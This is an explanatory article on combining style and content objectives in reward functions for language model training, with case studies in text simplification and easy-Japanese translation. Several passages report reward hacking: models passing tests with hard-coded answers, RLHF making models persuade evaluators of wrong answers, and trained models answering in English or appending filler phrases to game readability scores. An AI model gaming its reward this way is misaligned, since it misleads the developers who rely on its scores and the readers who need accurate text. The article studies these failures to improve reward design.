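# Combining style and content objectives in reward functions for language models

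## What a combined reward is and what a weighted sum does

A combined reward is a single number that developers compute from several scores and use to train a language model. One score may measure how easy a text is to read, another how well it keeps the meaning of a source, and another how long it is. Developers combine scores because a single measurement rarely covers everything they want from the writing. A good summary, for example, must be both faithful to its source and easy for its readers to follow. *SURF* (2026), a paper on trading off several objectives, lists style control, helpfulness, faithfulness and harmlessness among the criteria to balance in language models.

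The training method is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a reward function assigns each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) describes the language model in the field's usual terms as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned from example responses, and developers keep an unchanged copy of it as the *reference model*. The algorithm then searches for a policy that gets a high average reward without differing too much from the reference model.

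The reward can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, on these comparisons to score new ones. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the training objective has the same form in both settings and only the source of the reward differs. Developers can therefore add a reward model's score to the output of a readability formula and train on the total as they would on any other reward.

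### Style objectives and content objectives

Each score that goes into the total reward is a *reward component*. A style objective is a component that scores surface features such as word choice, readability, length, format, register or output language. A content objective is a component that scores what the text says, such as whether it preserves meaning, stays relevant, reaches the correct answer or gets its facts right.

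Style and content are hard to separate because changing a word can change both. Suppose a model rewrites a doctor's letter for a patient. If it replaces "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack", the letter becomes easier to read and keeps its meaning. If it replaces "tachycardia" with "a heart problem", the letter also becomes easier to read, but the patient no longer learns that the heart is beating too fast. A formula that rewards common words gives credit for both replacements. Similarly, a formula that rewards shorter letters gives credit for deleting a repeated sentence, but also for deleting the only sentence that states the dose.

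*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact way to separate style from content. It calls a surface feature spurious if the average true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features under study are fixed. Most developers would call length a matter of style, but it may not be spurious under this definition. It carries some information about quality, because extra words can hold extra facts. If so, a component that rewards or penalizes length also puts pressure on content, whatever its label.

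### The weighted sum and the GRPO advantage

The most common way to combine components is to multiply each by a fixed number and add the results. For k components the total reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where r₁ to rₖ are the component scores and w₁ to wₖ their weights. Work on decisions with several objectives uses the name *linear scalarization* for this step, since it turns a list of values into one value (a scalar). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear functions as by far the most popular choice for the purpose. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, illustrate it with a mine that yields several minerals. The components are the kilos of each mineral, the weights are the prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the money that the whole output would fetch.

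If a weighted sum gives content a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.5, one extra point of style makes up for the loss of half a point of content. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to this property of weighted sums, which it calls linear scalarization, because a gain in user satisfaction can offset a violation of safety or privacy that should not be negotiable. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If style scores run from 0 to 100 and content scores from 0 to 1, equal weights give style nearly all the influence.

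Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one algorithm that trains on such a total. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, computes the total reward of each, and converts the totals into *advantages*, the numbers that determine how far to raise or lower each response's probability. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, write the advantage for summed rewards as

advantage of a response = (its R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

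Training makes a response with an above-average total more likely and one with a below-average total less likely. The formula uses only the total, so two responses with the same R receive the same advantage even if one scored higher on content and the other on style. Ichihara and colleagues show that the component whose scores vary most can dominate the advantage.

### What the KL penalty does to the sum

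The penalty for moving away from the reference model uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy π and a reference π_ref it is the average, over responses sampled from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Training maximizes

average of R − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where the coefficient β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why developers want the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which they trained the reward model, and where the language is known to be reasonable. Without it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

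This objective has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced a training method of that name, contains a short derivation. Define a new distribution by tilting the reference towards high rewards:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives, for each prompt,

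average of R − β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π_opt)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π_opt and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π_opt. This result assumes that training can reach any distribution, and real algorithms only approximate π_opt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

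For a weighted sum, the exponential splits into one factor per component:

exp(R/β) = exp(w₁r₁/β) × exp(w₂r₂/β) × … × exp(wₖrₖ/β)

*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes several objectives into the exponent in this way, and *DeRaDiff* (2026) does the same for image-generating diffusion models. Each component multiplies the reference probability of a response up or down by its own factor. A low content score shrinks the probability, but a high enough style score can restore it, because no finite score makes a factor zero. (Multiplying the scores themselves is a different operation, and one low score then pulls down the whole product.)

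Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the factorization in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They trained a separate policy for each objective. At each step of generation, they took each policy's probability for each possible next word fragment, raised it to the power of that objective's weight, multiplied the results across policies, and chose the fragment with the highest product. For summaries of Reddit posts, they combined a policy for summary quality with one for faithfulness at eleven weightings, and the trade-offs were generally better than those of policies trained directly on the weighted sum. Direct training did better when they balanced harmlessness against humour.

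The weights and β are also not independent in this formula. Doubling every weight doubles R, and exp(2R/β) equals exp(R/(β/2)), so the effect is the same as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues state the general rule that multiplying the reward by c at a fixed β is equivalent to dividing β by c. A developer who raises two weights together to make both objectives count more therefore loosens the tie to the reference model.

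GRPO's advantage formula, however, divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, so doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator and leaves the advantage unchanged. Only the ratios between the weights affect the advantages, so the developer has to change β to loosen or tighten the KL penalty.

### Three responses, two scores

A small example shows what a weighted sum selects. Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, with these scores for content and style:

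- A: content 0.9, style 0.2 (accurate, hard to read)
- B: content 0.5, style 0.5 (a compromise)
- C: content 0.2, style 1.0 (easy to read, mostly wrong)

With a content weight of 1 and a style weight of w, the totals are 0.9 + 0.2w for A, 0.5 + 0.5w for B and 0.2 + w for C. A and C tie at w = 0.875, with 1.075 each. Below that value A has the highest total, and above it C does. B never has the highest total, because it beats A only when w is above 1.33 and beats C only when w is below 0.6. If GRPO samples one of each at w = 0.875, A and C receive advantages of about +0.71 and B receives about −1.41, so training makes B, the compromise, less likely.

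B loses because it lies below the straight line between A and C on a plot of content against style. At a content score of 0.5, the style score on that line is about 0.66, and B's is 0.5. A policy that gives A and C equally often averages 0.55 for content and 0.6 for style, which is better than B on both.

Roijers and colleagues describe the same situation in their mining example. One site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third yields some of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but there may be no prices at which that site has the highest weighted sum.

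*Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that if one policy is used with probability λ and another the rest of the time, the mixture's expected return is the matching weighted average of their returns. The set of achievable expected returns is therefore convex, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof by Lu and colleagues that, for policies that choose at random, linear weights can find every *Pareto-optimal* policy. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy can improve on it in one objective without a loss in another. The paper adds that the result does not hold for deterministic policies, which always make the same choice.

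Some papers on language models appear to contradict this. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed linear weights provably miss the non-convex parts of the trade-off curve, and in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) a learning algorithm run with eleven weight settings missed such solutions in small test environments. The claims are compatible because the curve's shape depends on what it describes. A language model samples its responses, so if it can represent every mixture of them, the curve of its best average scores has no inward dents for fixed weights to miss. Single responses such as B can still sit in a dent, and a network with limited capacity may be unable to produce every mixture.

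Whether a good average is enough depends on the use. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) compares two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can offset late days with early ones. The other pays a fine for every late arrival and needs to be on time every day. The two need different policies, but a linear function ranks policies the same way for both. A person who asks a chatbot one question is usually in the second commuter's position, because an accurate answer to somebody else does not help the person who received C.

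The KL penalty makes the switch from A to C gradual, because the optimal policy gives every response some probability. The table shows π_opt for β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third.

| Style weight w | A | B | C | Average content | Average style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| 0.875 | 44.4% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
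| 1 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Doubling the style weight from 0.5 to 1 nearly triples the average style score, but doubling it again adds only about a third. Hayes and colleagues warn more generally that the relation between a weight and the outcome it is meant to control may well be non-linear. The outcome also depends on the reference model and on β. If the reference model gives B 80% of the probability and A and C 10% each, B keeps about 50% at w = 0.875, and halving β cuts B's share to 20%.

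### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the goal it stands for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a program that spun in circles to collect points in a racing game and never finished the race, and language models that passed software tests with hard-coded answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that RLHF can also make models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accept wrong answers more often. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a measured reward is "unhackable" relative to the true reward if raising the expected measured reward can never lower the expected true reward.

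By that standard, a weighted sum can be hackable even when every component is accurate. Suppose readers need a response to score at least 0.4 on both components, so that only B of the three is acceptable. The reference model in the table gives B a third of the time. Training at w = 0.875 reduces that share to 11%, but a developer who watched only the training curves would see steady improvement, because the average total rises from 1.03 to 1.06 and both component averages rise slightly.

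To judge a combined reward, we therefore need to know how its designers combined the components, chose the weights and checked the result. Adding the components lets a strong score make up for a weak one, while other ways of combining them limit how far it can. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual way of choosing weights as semi-blind, because engineers guess some values, train, look at the behaviour, and adjust until it seems acceptable, without seeing what most other values would have produced. Lamparth and colleagues study faults that appear only in what the trained policy writes, which scores on a fixed collection of responses, an *audit set*, can miss. Even when designers test the policy's own responses, they need to count how many individual responses meet every requirement, as well as calculating averages.

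## Sentence simplification: adding or multiplying simplicity and meaning

Text simplification means rewriting a text in easier language while keeping its meaning. Style and content conflict here because leaving out part of a sentence is one of the surest ways to make it easier. Some designers add a simplicity score to a meaning score, and others multiply the two. The choice affects how much meaning a system can lose for the sake of easier wording.

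### DRESS: a weighted sum

Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early system of this kind, called DRESS. They started from a small neural network that had learned from pairs of complex and simple sentences. Their main dataset was Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children at several grade levels. In Newsela, 73% of the words in the simple sentences come straight from the originals, so a network that imitates these pairs mostly learns to copy. To make it rewrite more, Zhang and Lapata continued training with the reward

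R = 1 × simplicity + 0.25 × relevance + 0.5 × fluency

The simplicity component uses SARI, which compares the output with the original sentence and a human simplification, called the *reference*. SARI scores the words and short phrases that the output adds, keeps and deletes, then averages the three scores. Suppose the original is "The physician commenced treatment" and the reference is "The doctor started treatment". The output "The doctor commenced treatment" gets credit for adding "doctor", deleting "physician" and keeping "treatment", but loses some credit for keeping "commenced".

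SARI works best with several references for each sentence, but most training data have only one, which is often a poor match. Zhang and Lapata therefore also computed reverse SARI, which treats the output as the reference and scores the human version against it. If the output is reasonable, a low reverse score suggests that the reference is poor. Within the simplicity component, they weighted ordinary SARI at 0.1 and reverse SARI at 0.9.

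For relevance, a second network converts the original and the output into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows. For fluency, a language model trained on simple sentences gives each word of the output a probability, and the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

Zhang and Lapata tuned the three weights on the Newsela development set and reused them on two Wikipedia datasets. With these weights, a drop in relevance from 0.95 to 0.75 lowers the reward by 0.05, which a gain of 0.05 in simplicity offsets.

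To check readability, they used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a formula that estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Splitting a 20-word sentence into two 10-word sentences lowers the grade by 3.9, even if every word stays the same. On Newsela, reinforcement learning lowered the average grade from 5.1 to 4.1 and raised SARI from 24.1 to 27.4. It also raised crowd workers' average simplicity rating for 100 test sentences from 2.56 to 3.10 on a five-point scale. Their average rating for preserved meaning barely changed, from 2.99 to 2.94. The editors' own versions averaged only 2.81 for preserved meaning, since editors cut material too.

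Most of the change came from cutting. The average output shrank from 17.0 to 14.2 words, and deletions rose from 6.0 to 8.5 per sentence, while word substitutions fell from 1.7 to 1.4. For example, DRESS left out the move to Capitol when simplifying a sentence about a record executive who ran Columbia Records before joining Capitol.

The human ratings also cast doubt on SARI. Hybrid, an older system, had a better SARI score (30.0) than DRESS and a slightly lower grade level, but people gave it the lowest overall rating of any system, 2.73 against 3.23 for DRESS.

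### Keep it Simple: a product

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to simplify whole paragraphs of news without any reference simplifications. Their reward is

R = simplicity × fluency × salience × guardrails

Every factor lies between 0 and 1. Laban and colleagues chose to multiply them because the product drops sharply when any one factor does, so the model cannot get a high reward by doing well on only some of them.

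Simplicity is itself the product of a sentence score and a word score. The sentence score measures how close the paragraph's drop in Flesch–Kincaid grade is to a target. Laban and colleagues first used a target of four grades for every text, then found that Newsela's editors simplify hard paragraphs more than easy ones. In the final version, the target is a drop of 3.1 grades for a paragraph at grade 10 and 5.6 for one at grade 14.

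The word score uses word frequency because common words tend to be easier. It measures frequency on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8, on which "vigorous" is 3.54 and "strong" is 5.23. The program subtracts the average frequency of the deleted words from that of the inserted words. The score is 1 when the difference is 0.4, the median in human simplifications, and falls to 0 when the difference reaches 0 or 0.8. This can penalize a good edit. If a model changes only "vigorous" to "strong", the difference is 1.69, which makes the word score, and therefore the whole reward, 0 under the published formula.

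The fluency score has two parts. The first compares the output's probability under a language model with the original's. The second is a classifier that tries to tell GPT-2's paragraphs from real ones. Laban and colleagues added the classifier, and retrained it throughout training, because GPT-2 could learn to exploit a fixed scorer, for example by changing capital letters.

Salience is the content objective. The program blanks out about 40% of the words in the original paragraph, and another model tries to fill them in after reading the simplification. The more blanks it fills correctly, the higher the score.

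The two guardrails each give 1 or 0. The first gives 0 if the output is less than 0.6 times or more than 1.5 times the length of the original. The second gives 0 if the output mentions a person, place or organization that the original does not. This rule also rejects some correct rewrites, such as replacing "La Paz" with "Bolivia", but Laban and colleagues found that new names in generated text were mostly errors.

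On 500 Newsela paragraphs, the trained model had the highest SARI of the five systems compared, and all its outputs had a lower Flesch–Kincaid grade than the originals. Because the reward included the Flesch–Kincaid formula, the result on Lexile, a readability measure outside the reward, is more informative. Lexile improved for 72% of the model's outputs, against 79% of the editors' versions. The model also kept less of the content than the editors did, with a salience score of 0.64 against 0.75.

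In a separate study, crowd workers read news texts and answered questions until every answer was right. They took 18% less time with the model's texts than with the originals, averaging 143 seconds instead of 174. Part of this gain came from the model's texts being 13% shorter. Corrected for length, the speed-up was a factor of 1.06 for the model's texts and 1.15 for the editors' versions.

One of the study's texts contains an error that none of the components prevented. The original says that 54 library camps "were held virtually", and the simplification says they "were held mostly". The simplified sentence is almost the same length as the original and adds no new names, so neither guardrail applies, and a single wrong word reduces salience only slightly.

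Laban and colleagues also trained three models, each without one component of the reward. The model trained without the fluency component wrote fragments such as "The of.. To mark.", yet its SARI rose from 0.709 to 0.718 and the share of its outputs with a better Lexile score rose from 72% to 95%. A developer who relied on these metrics would have chosen the broken model. Removing the salience component raised the salience score from 0.64 to 0.70, although it should have lowered it. Chance may explain this, since they trained only one model for each ablation and noted that results vary between runs. None of the ablations replaced the product with a sum, so the experiment does not show how much multiplying the components contributed.

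### What multiplication gains and costs

The three responses from the previous section show the difference. A is accurate but hard to read, C is easy but mostly wrong, and B is the compromise that no weighted sum would select. Multiplying content by style gives

- A: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- B: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- C: 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20

B now has the highest reward. If GRPO samples one of each, B's advantage is about +1.36, compared with −1.41 under the weighted sum. Alternating between A and C does not help either, because the policy's average reward is then 0.19. The program multiplies the scores of each response before averaging over responses, so an accurate answer to one reader cannot make up for a wrong answer to another.

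When component scores are multiplied, an error in one can hide differences in the others. Suppose a faulty meaning scorer gives two accurate paraphrases 0.02 each, but one is much easier to read, so their style scores are 1.0 and 0.2. Their products are 0.020 and 0.004, which removes most of the difference in style. An unweighted sum would keep the difference at 0.8. Guardrails can remove the signal entirely. Laban and colleagues sampled eight simplifications of each paragraph and compared each reward with the average of the eight. If all eight break a guardrail, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that paragraph.

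A minimum value can reduce this problem. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for turning page images into text, multiplies content scores by a factor for output length. For outputs that are too short, the factor cannot fall below 0.3, so a partial page still gets some credit for correct content. The designers also avoided subtracting a penalty for short outputs, because an empty output could then score higher than one covering half the page.

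Priorities are also harder to set with a product. A designer can double the weight on content in a sum, but doubling the content score in a product doubles every response's reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. The designer has to use exponents instead. With content² × style, A wins with 0.162, while B gets 0.125 and C gets 0.04. B has the highest reward only while the exponent on content is between about 0.76 and 1.56, and exponents are harder to interpret than the weights in a sum.

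### Rare words that patients need

Phatak, Savage and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning (TESLEA)*, used Laban and colleagues' word score to simplify summaries of medical research, but returned to a weighted sum of the word score, a Flesch–Kincaid component and a relevance component. The relevance component measures the cosine similarity between the output and a plain-language summary by the medical researchers.

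After training, the outputs had an average grade of 11.8, compared with 14.4 for the technical abstracts and 13.1 for the human summaries. In a sample of 50, the outputs averaged only 131 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 270 for the human summaries and 498 for the abstracts. Some contained false statements, most often that the evidence was current up to a certain date. Human summaries often include such a sentence, so inventing one may have raised the relevance score. Three experts rated the texts 4.34 out of 5 for fluency and 3.78 for factual accuracy. SARI did not help identify the weak texts, since its correlation with the experts' ratings of adequacy was 0.01.

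Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024), in *Health Text Simplification*, adapted this reward for cancer information but left out the word-frequency component, because it would penalize rare but medically significant terms. In one example from their data, the original sentence mentions "precancerous polyps", and the nurses who simplified it wrote about "growths in your colon or rectum called precancerous polyps". They kept the rare term and explained it, since patients will hear it from their doctors. A word-frequency reward favours replacing "polyps" with "growths", which would leave patients without the name of what the doctor may find. Rahman and colleagues ran no version with the component, so they did not measure how much meaning would have been lost.

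They also changed how they combined the remaining scores. They first tried weighted averages, which gave inconsistent results and lower performance, and then switched to the harmonic mean. Like a product, the harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. For A, B and C it gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33, so B again scores highest.

The harmonic mean did not solve the problem by itself. Training Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, on the harmonic mean of readability and relevance lowered the average grade level from 9.0 to 7.4, but it also lowered SARI from 25.2 to 20.4 and reduced word overlap with the nurses' versions. Replacing relevance with a classifier trained to tell the nurses' simplifications from the originals improved the results.

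With that reward, their best model preserved meaning almost as well as human writers did. Three nurse practitioners compared its output with human simplifications for 104 sentences, and in 84% of judgements they found that both versions preserved the meaning equally well. But the model had lowered the average grade only from 8.1 to 7.7, so it had few opportunities to distort the meaning. GPT-4, using prompts alone, reached grade 4.8. The nurse practitioners found its text easier to understand than the human version in 51% of judgements and harder in 38%, but they judged that the human version preserved the meaning better in 55% and GPT-4's in 10%.

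### Tuning the weight on common words

*Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Sterman and colleagues, 2024) made common words the main goal. It trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to rewrite research abstracts for readers without a college degree. The first reward was the Automated Readability Index, a grade-level formula based on sentence length and letters per word. The model took shortcuts and sometimes reduced an abstract to a single sentence.

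They then split readability into two components:

R = 4.0 × word accessibility − w × words per sentence

Word accessibility is the natural logarithm of a word's frequency in a billion words of English Wikipedia. It is 11.8 for "big" and 7.3 for "colossal". For the reward, Wang and colleagues subtracted 10 and set negative results to 0, which leaves 1.8 for "big" and 0 for "colossal". Raising the average accessibility by 0.1 is worth as much as shortening the average sentence by two words when w is 0.2, or by eight words when w is 0.05.

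No component of the reward measures meaning. Wang and colleagues relied instead on a KL penalty, which kept the policy near a reference model that had already learned to write summaries for non-specialists. They point out that without this penalty, the model could get a high reward by repeating a common word such as "is".

Wang and colleagues found the weight of 4.0 by trying random values after checking their training setup on a simpler task. Values near 4.0 gave stable training and a good balance between readability and preserved meaning. They then adjusted this weight together with β, the strength of the KL penalty, to keep training from collapsing and the text from drifting away from the original meaning. They acknowledge that there may be better settings.

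When Wang and colleagues raised w to 0.5, training collapsed within a few hundred steps. The model had begun to add phrases such as "All rights reserved." to its summaries, since a very short final sentence lowers the average sentence length. At lower values of w, the same phrases appeared more slowly and grew more common as training continued. They therefore stopped training early and kept the version of the model from just before the text began to deteriorate. Their final results, on 200 abstracts, depend on that choice as well as on the weights.

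| Training | Grade level | Words per sentence | Word accessibility | Similarity to human summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 0.64 |
| Readability formula only | 12.6 | 16.4 | 12.0 | 0.64 |
| w = 0.05 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 0.62 |
| w = 0.1 | 13.3 | 19.3 | 12.4 | 0.64 |
| w = 0.2 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 0.63 |

The readability formula and the combined reward with w = 0.2 reached nearly the same grade level. Both shortened sentences, but only the combined reward changed the vocabulary much. Similarity to the human summaries stayed almost constant, but this measure can miss small changes in meaning. For example, one abstract said that zinc stops the *outward* movement of part of a protein, and the simplified version said only that it stops parts from moving. The three annotators, who checked 5% of the outputs by hand, could not tell without expert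 knowledge whether this was a factual error.

Both components of this reward always increase as the text gets simpler, so the model can keep earning more reward by simplifying text that is already easy enough. *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer, 2023) instead gives the highest reward for matching a requested score on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text. Missing the target by 10 points leaves 61% of the maximum reward, and missing by 20 leaves 14%. Training reduced the average miss from 15.1 to 11.8 points. A target discourages oversimplification but does not remove the conflict with content. Ribeiro and colleagues still found that more readable summaries tended to be less specific and informative.

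### Newer systems

This kind of training is still necessary with current language models. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) asked several models to rewrite Wikipedia texts for language learners. At the easiest English level, only 45% of GPT-5.2's content words were suitable for beginners. They then used GRPO to train a much smaller 4-billion-parameter model in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

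Their reward is a weighted sum of vocabulary, coherence and meaning scores. The vocabulary component measures how much the simplification increases the share of words at or below the learner's level. For coherence, a larger language model rates how natural the text sounds. The meaning component matches each original sentence with its simplification and uses another model to judge whether each follows from the other. A pair scores 1 if both do, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. This can catch lost detail that cosine similarity may overlook. For example, "The patient has a heart problem" follows from "The patient has tachycardia", but not the reverse, so the pair should score 0.5.

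After training, the small model used a higher share of words suited to the learner's level than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 did, and Jeong and colleagues report that its texts kept the original meaning and fluency. A weighted sum that includes a direct measure of meaning can therefore make vocabulary easier without an evident loss of content. In *RephQA* (2025), training on readability with a variant of GRPO that targets technical terms cut the grade level of answers to public health questions by 41% on average, but their accuracy often declined.

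Other recent designs mix addition and multiplication. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) starts from SARI and subtracts 0.5 if the model copies the original when the reference does not. It then multiplies the result by a length factor, because long outputs had raised SARI by including more words that happened to match the reference. *RLDE* (2026), a system for editing documents, uses a sum but subtracts a penalty only if similarity to the previous draft falls below a threshold, so small changes in meaning are not penalized. Below the threshold, the penalty grows as the meaning changes more.

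The closest direct test of adding against multiplying comes from outside simplification. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained models to give shorter responses without losing quality, as measured by a reward model. Multiplying the quality score by a length factor shortened the responses while matching the quality of ordinary GRPO. Adding a length term only for responses above a quality threshold did worse at every threshold tested and made the responses too short. The paper attributes this to the sudden jump in reward at the threshold. A plain weighted sum, like the one Jeong and colleagues used, has no such jump, so the result is not evidence against it.

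## Translation into easy Japanese: the score that varies most takes over

The designers of the simplification systems set their reward weights by hand. In GRPO training, the spread of each component's scores acts as a second, unintended set of weights. Ichihara and colleagues studied this effect in machine translation. They trained small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, which helps children and non-native speakers and is useful for emergency information.

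### A readability formula that favours English

Their reward adds a content score and a style score with equal weights. The content score is BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a human reference translation and estimates how close the two are in meaning. The style score is jReadability, a formula by Jae-ho Lee and Yoichiro Hasebe for people learning Japanese. The page for PyPI's *jreadability*, a free software version, gives it as

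readability = 11.724 − 0.056 × words per sentence − 0.126 × kango − 0.042 × wago − 0.145 × verbs − 0.044 × particles

The last four quantities are percentages of the words in the text. Kango are words of Chinese origin, wago are native Japanese words, and particles are short grammatical words such as the subject marker *ga*. Higher scores mean easier text, and the six reading levels run from 0.5 to 6.5. A text with 15 words per sentence, 20% kango, 50% wago, 10% verbs and 25% particles scores 3.7, which is lower-intermediate.

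Everything after the constant is a deduction, and most of the deductions depend on Japanese words. If the program recognizes no Japanese words, verbs or particles in an English text with sentences of the same length, the text scores 10.9, far above the easiest level. (Ichihara and colleagues report readability between 0 and 1, so they probably rescaled the formula's output.)

GRPO training pushed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters, towards this loophole. The model was trained on the 2021–2023 test sets of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. On the 2024 test set, its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were in English. In one example, it turned a sentence about technology and working from home into simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for BLEURT. The same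 base model, trained with the remedy described below, produced a Japanese translation that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for BLEURT. The English version scored 0.12 lower on content but 0.59 higher on style, so its total was higher, 1.56 against 1.09.

### How spread turns into weight

Ichihara and colleagues measured a component's influence by calculating the correlation between its scores and the advantage, assuming a very large group. A correlation near 1 means the advantage closely follows the component, and one near 0 means the component hardly affects it.

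Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, leave a correlation unchanged, so it is enough to correlate r₁ with the total r₁ + r₂. The covariance of r₁ with the total is its own variance plus its covariance with r₂. Dividing by the two standard deviations, σ₁ for the component and σ for the total, gives

correlation of r₁ with the advantage = (σ₁² + cov(r₁, r₂)) / (σ₁ × σ)

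If the components are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to σ₁/σ, where σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²). With standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.10, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second component therefore accounts for 96% (0.98²) of the variation in the advantage.

The translation scores had a similar imbalance. Across Llama's translations of 206 literary passages, the standard deviation was 0.204 for readability and 0.065 for BLEURT. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the correlation with the advantage would be 0.95 for readability and 0.30 for BLEURT. These correlations are only a rough guide, because the standard deviations were measured across different passages, while GRPO compares several translations of the same passage.

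Negative covariance can make the imbalance worse. Suppose more accurate translations tend to be harder to read, with a correlation of −0.5 between the content and readability scores. If their standard deviations are 1 and 5, respectively, the covariance is −2.5 and σ is √21, or 4.58. The content score's correlation with the advantage is then (1 − 2.5)/4.58, or −0.33. Responses with better content therefore tend to receive lower advantages, even though a higher content score adds to the reward. With these standard deviations, this happens whenever the correlation between the two scores is below −0.2. Ichihara and colleagues measured a negative correlation between BLEURT and readability while training with their own method. A strong enough negative correlation under GRPO would explain why BLEURT fell during training instead of just failing to improve.

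### Normalizing each component first

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO (multi-objective GRPO), changes the order of the steps. It normalizes each component within the group and then adds the results:

advantage = (r₁ − mean of r₁) / σ₁ + (r₂ − mean of r₂) / σ₂

Each term now has a standard deviation of 1. If the two components are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, and each component's correlation with the advantage is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For K uncorrelated components, the correlation is 1/√K. The units no longer matter, since multiplying all BLEURT scores by 100 also multiplies their standard deviation by 100, and the two factors cancel.

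Two normalized components always have equal influence, even if they are correlated, but three may not, because normalization doesn't correct for two components measuring the same thing. If a developer adds a second readability formula that ranks every response exactly as the first does, and content is uncorrelated with both, each formula has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while content has only 0.45.

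The table shows the Japanese results for three models of about 3 billion parameters each. Sarashina is a Japanese model and Qwen a Chinese one. Each cell lists BLEURT, readability and win rate. The win rate is how often OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's, so 50% means no preference. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

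| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% |

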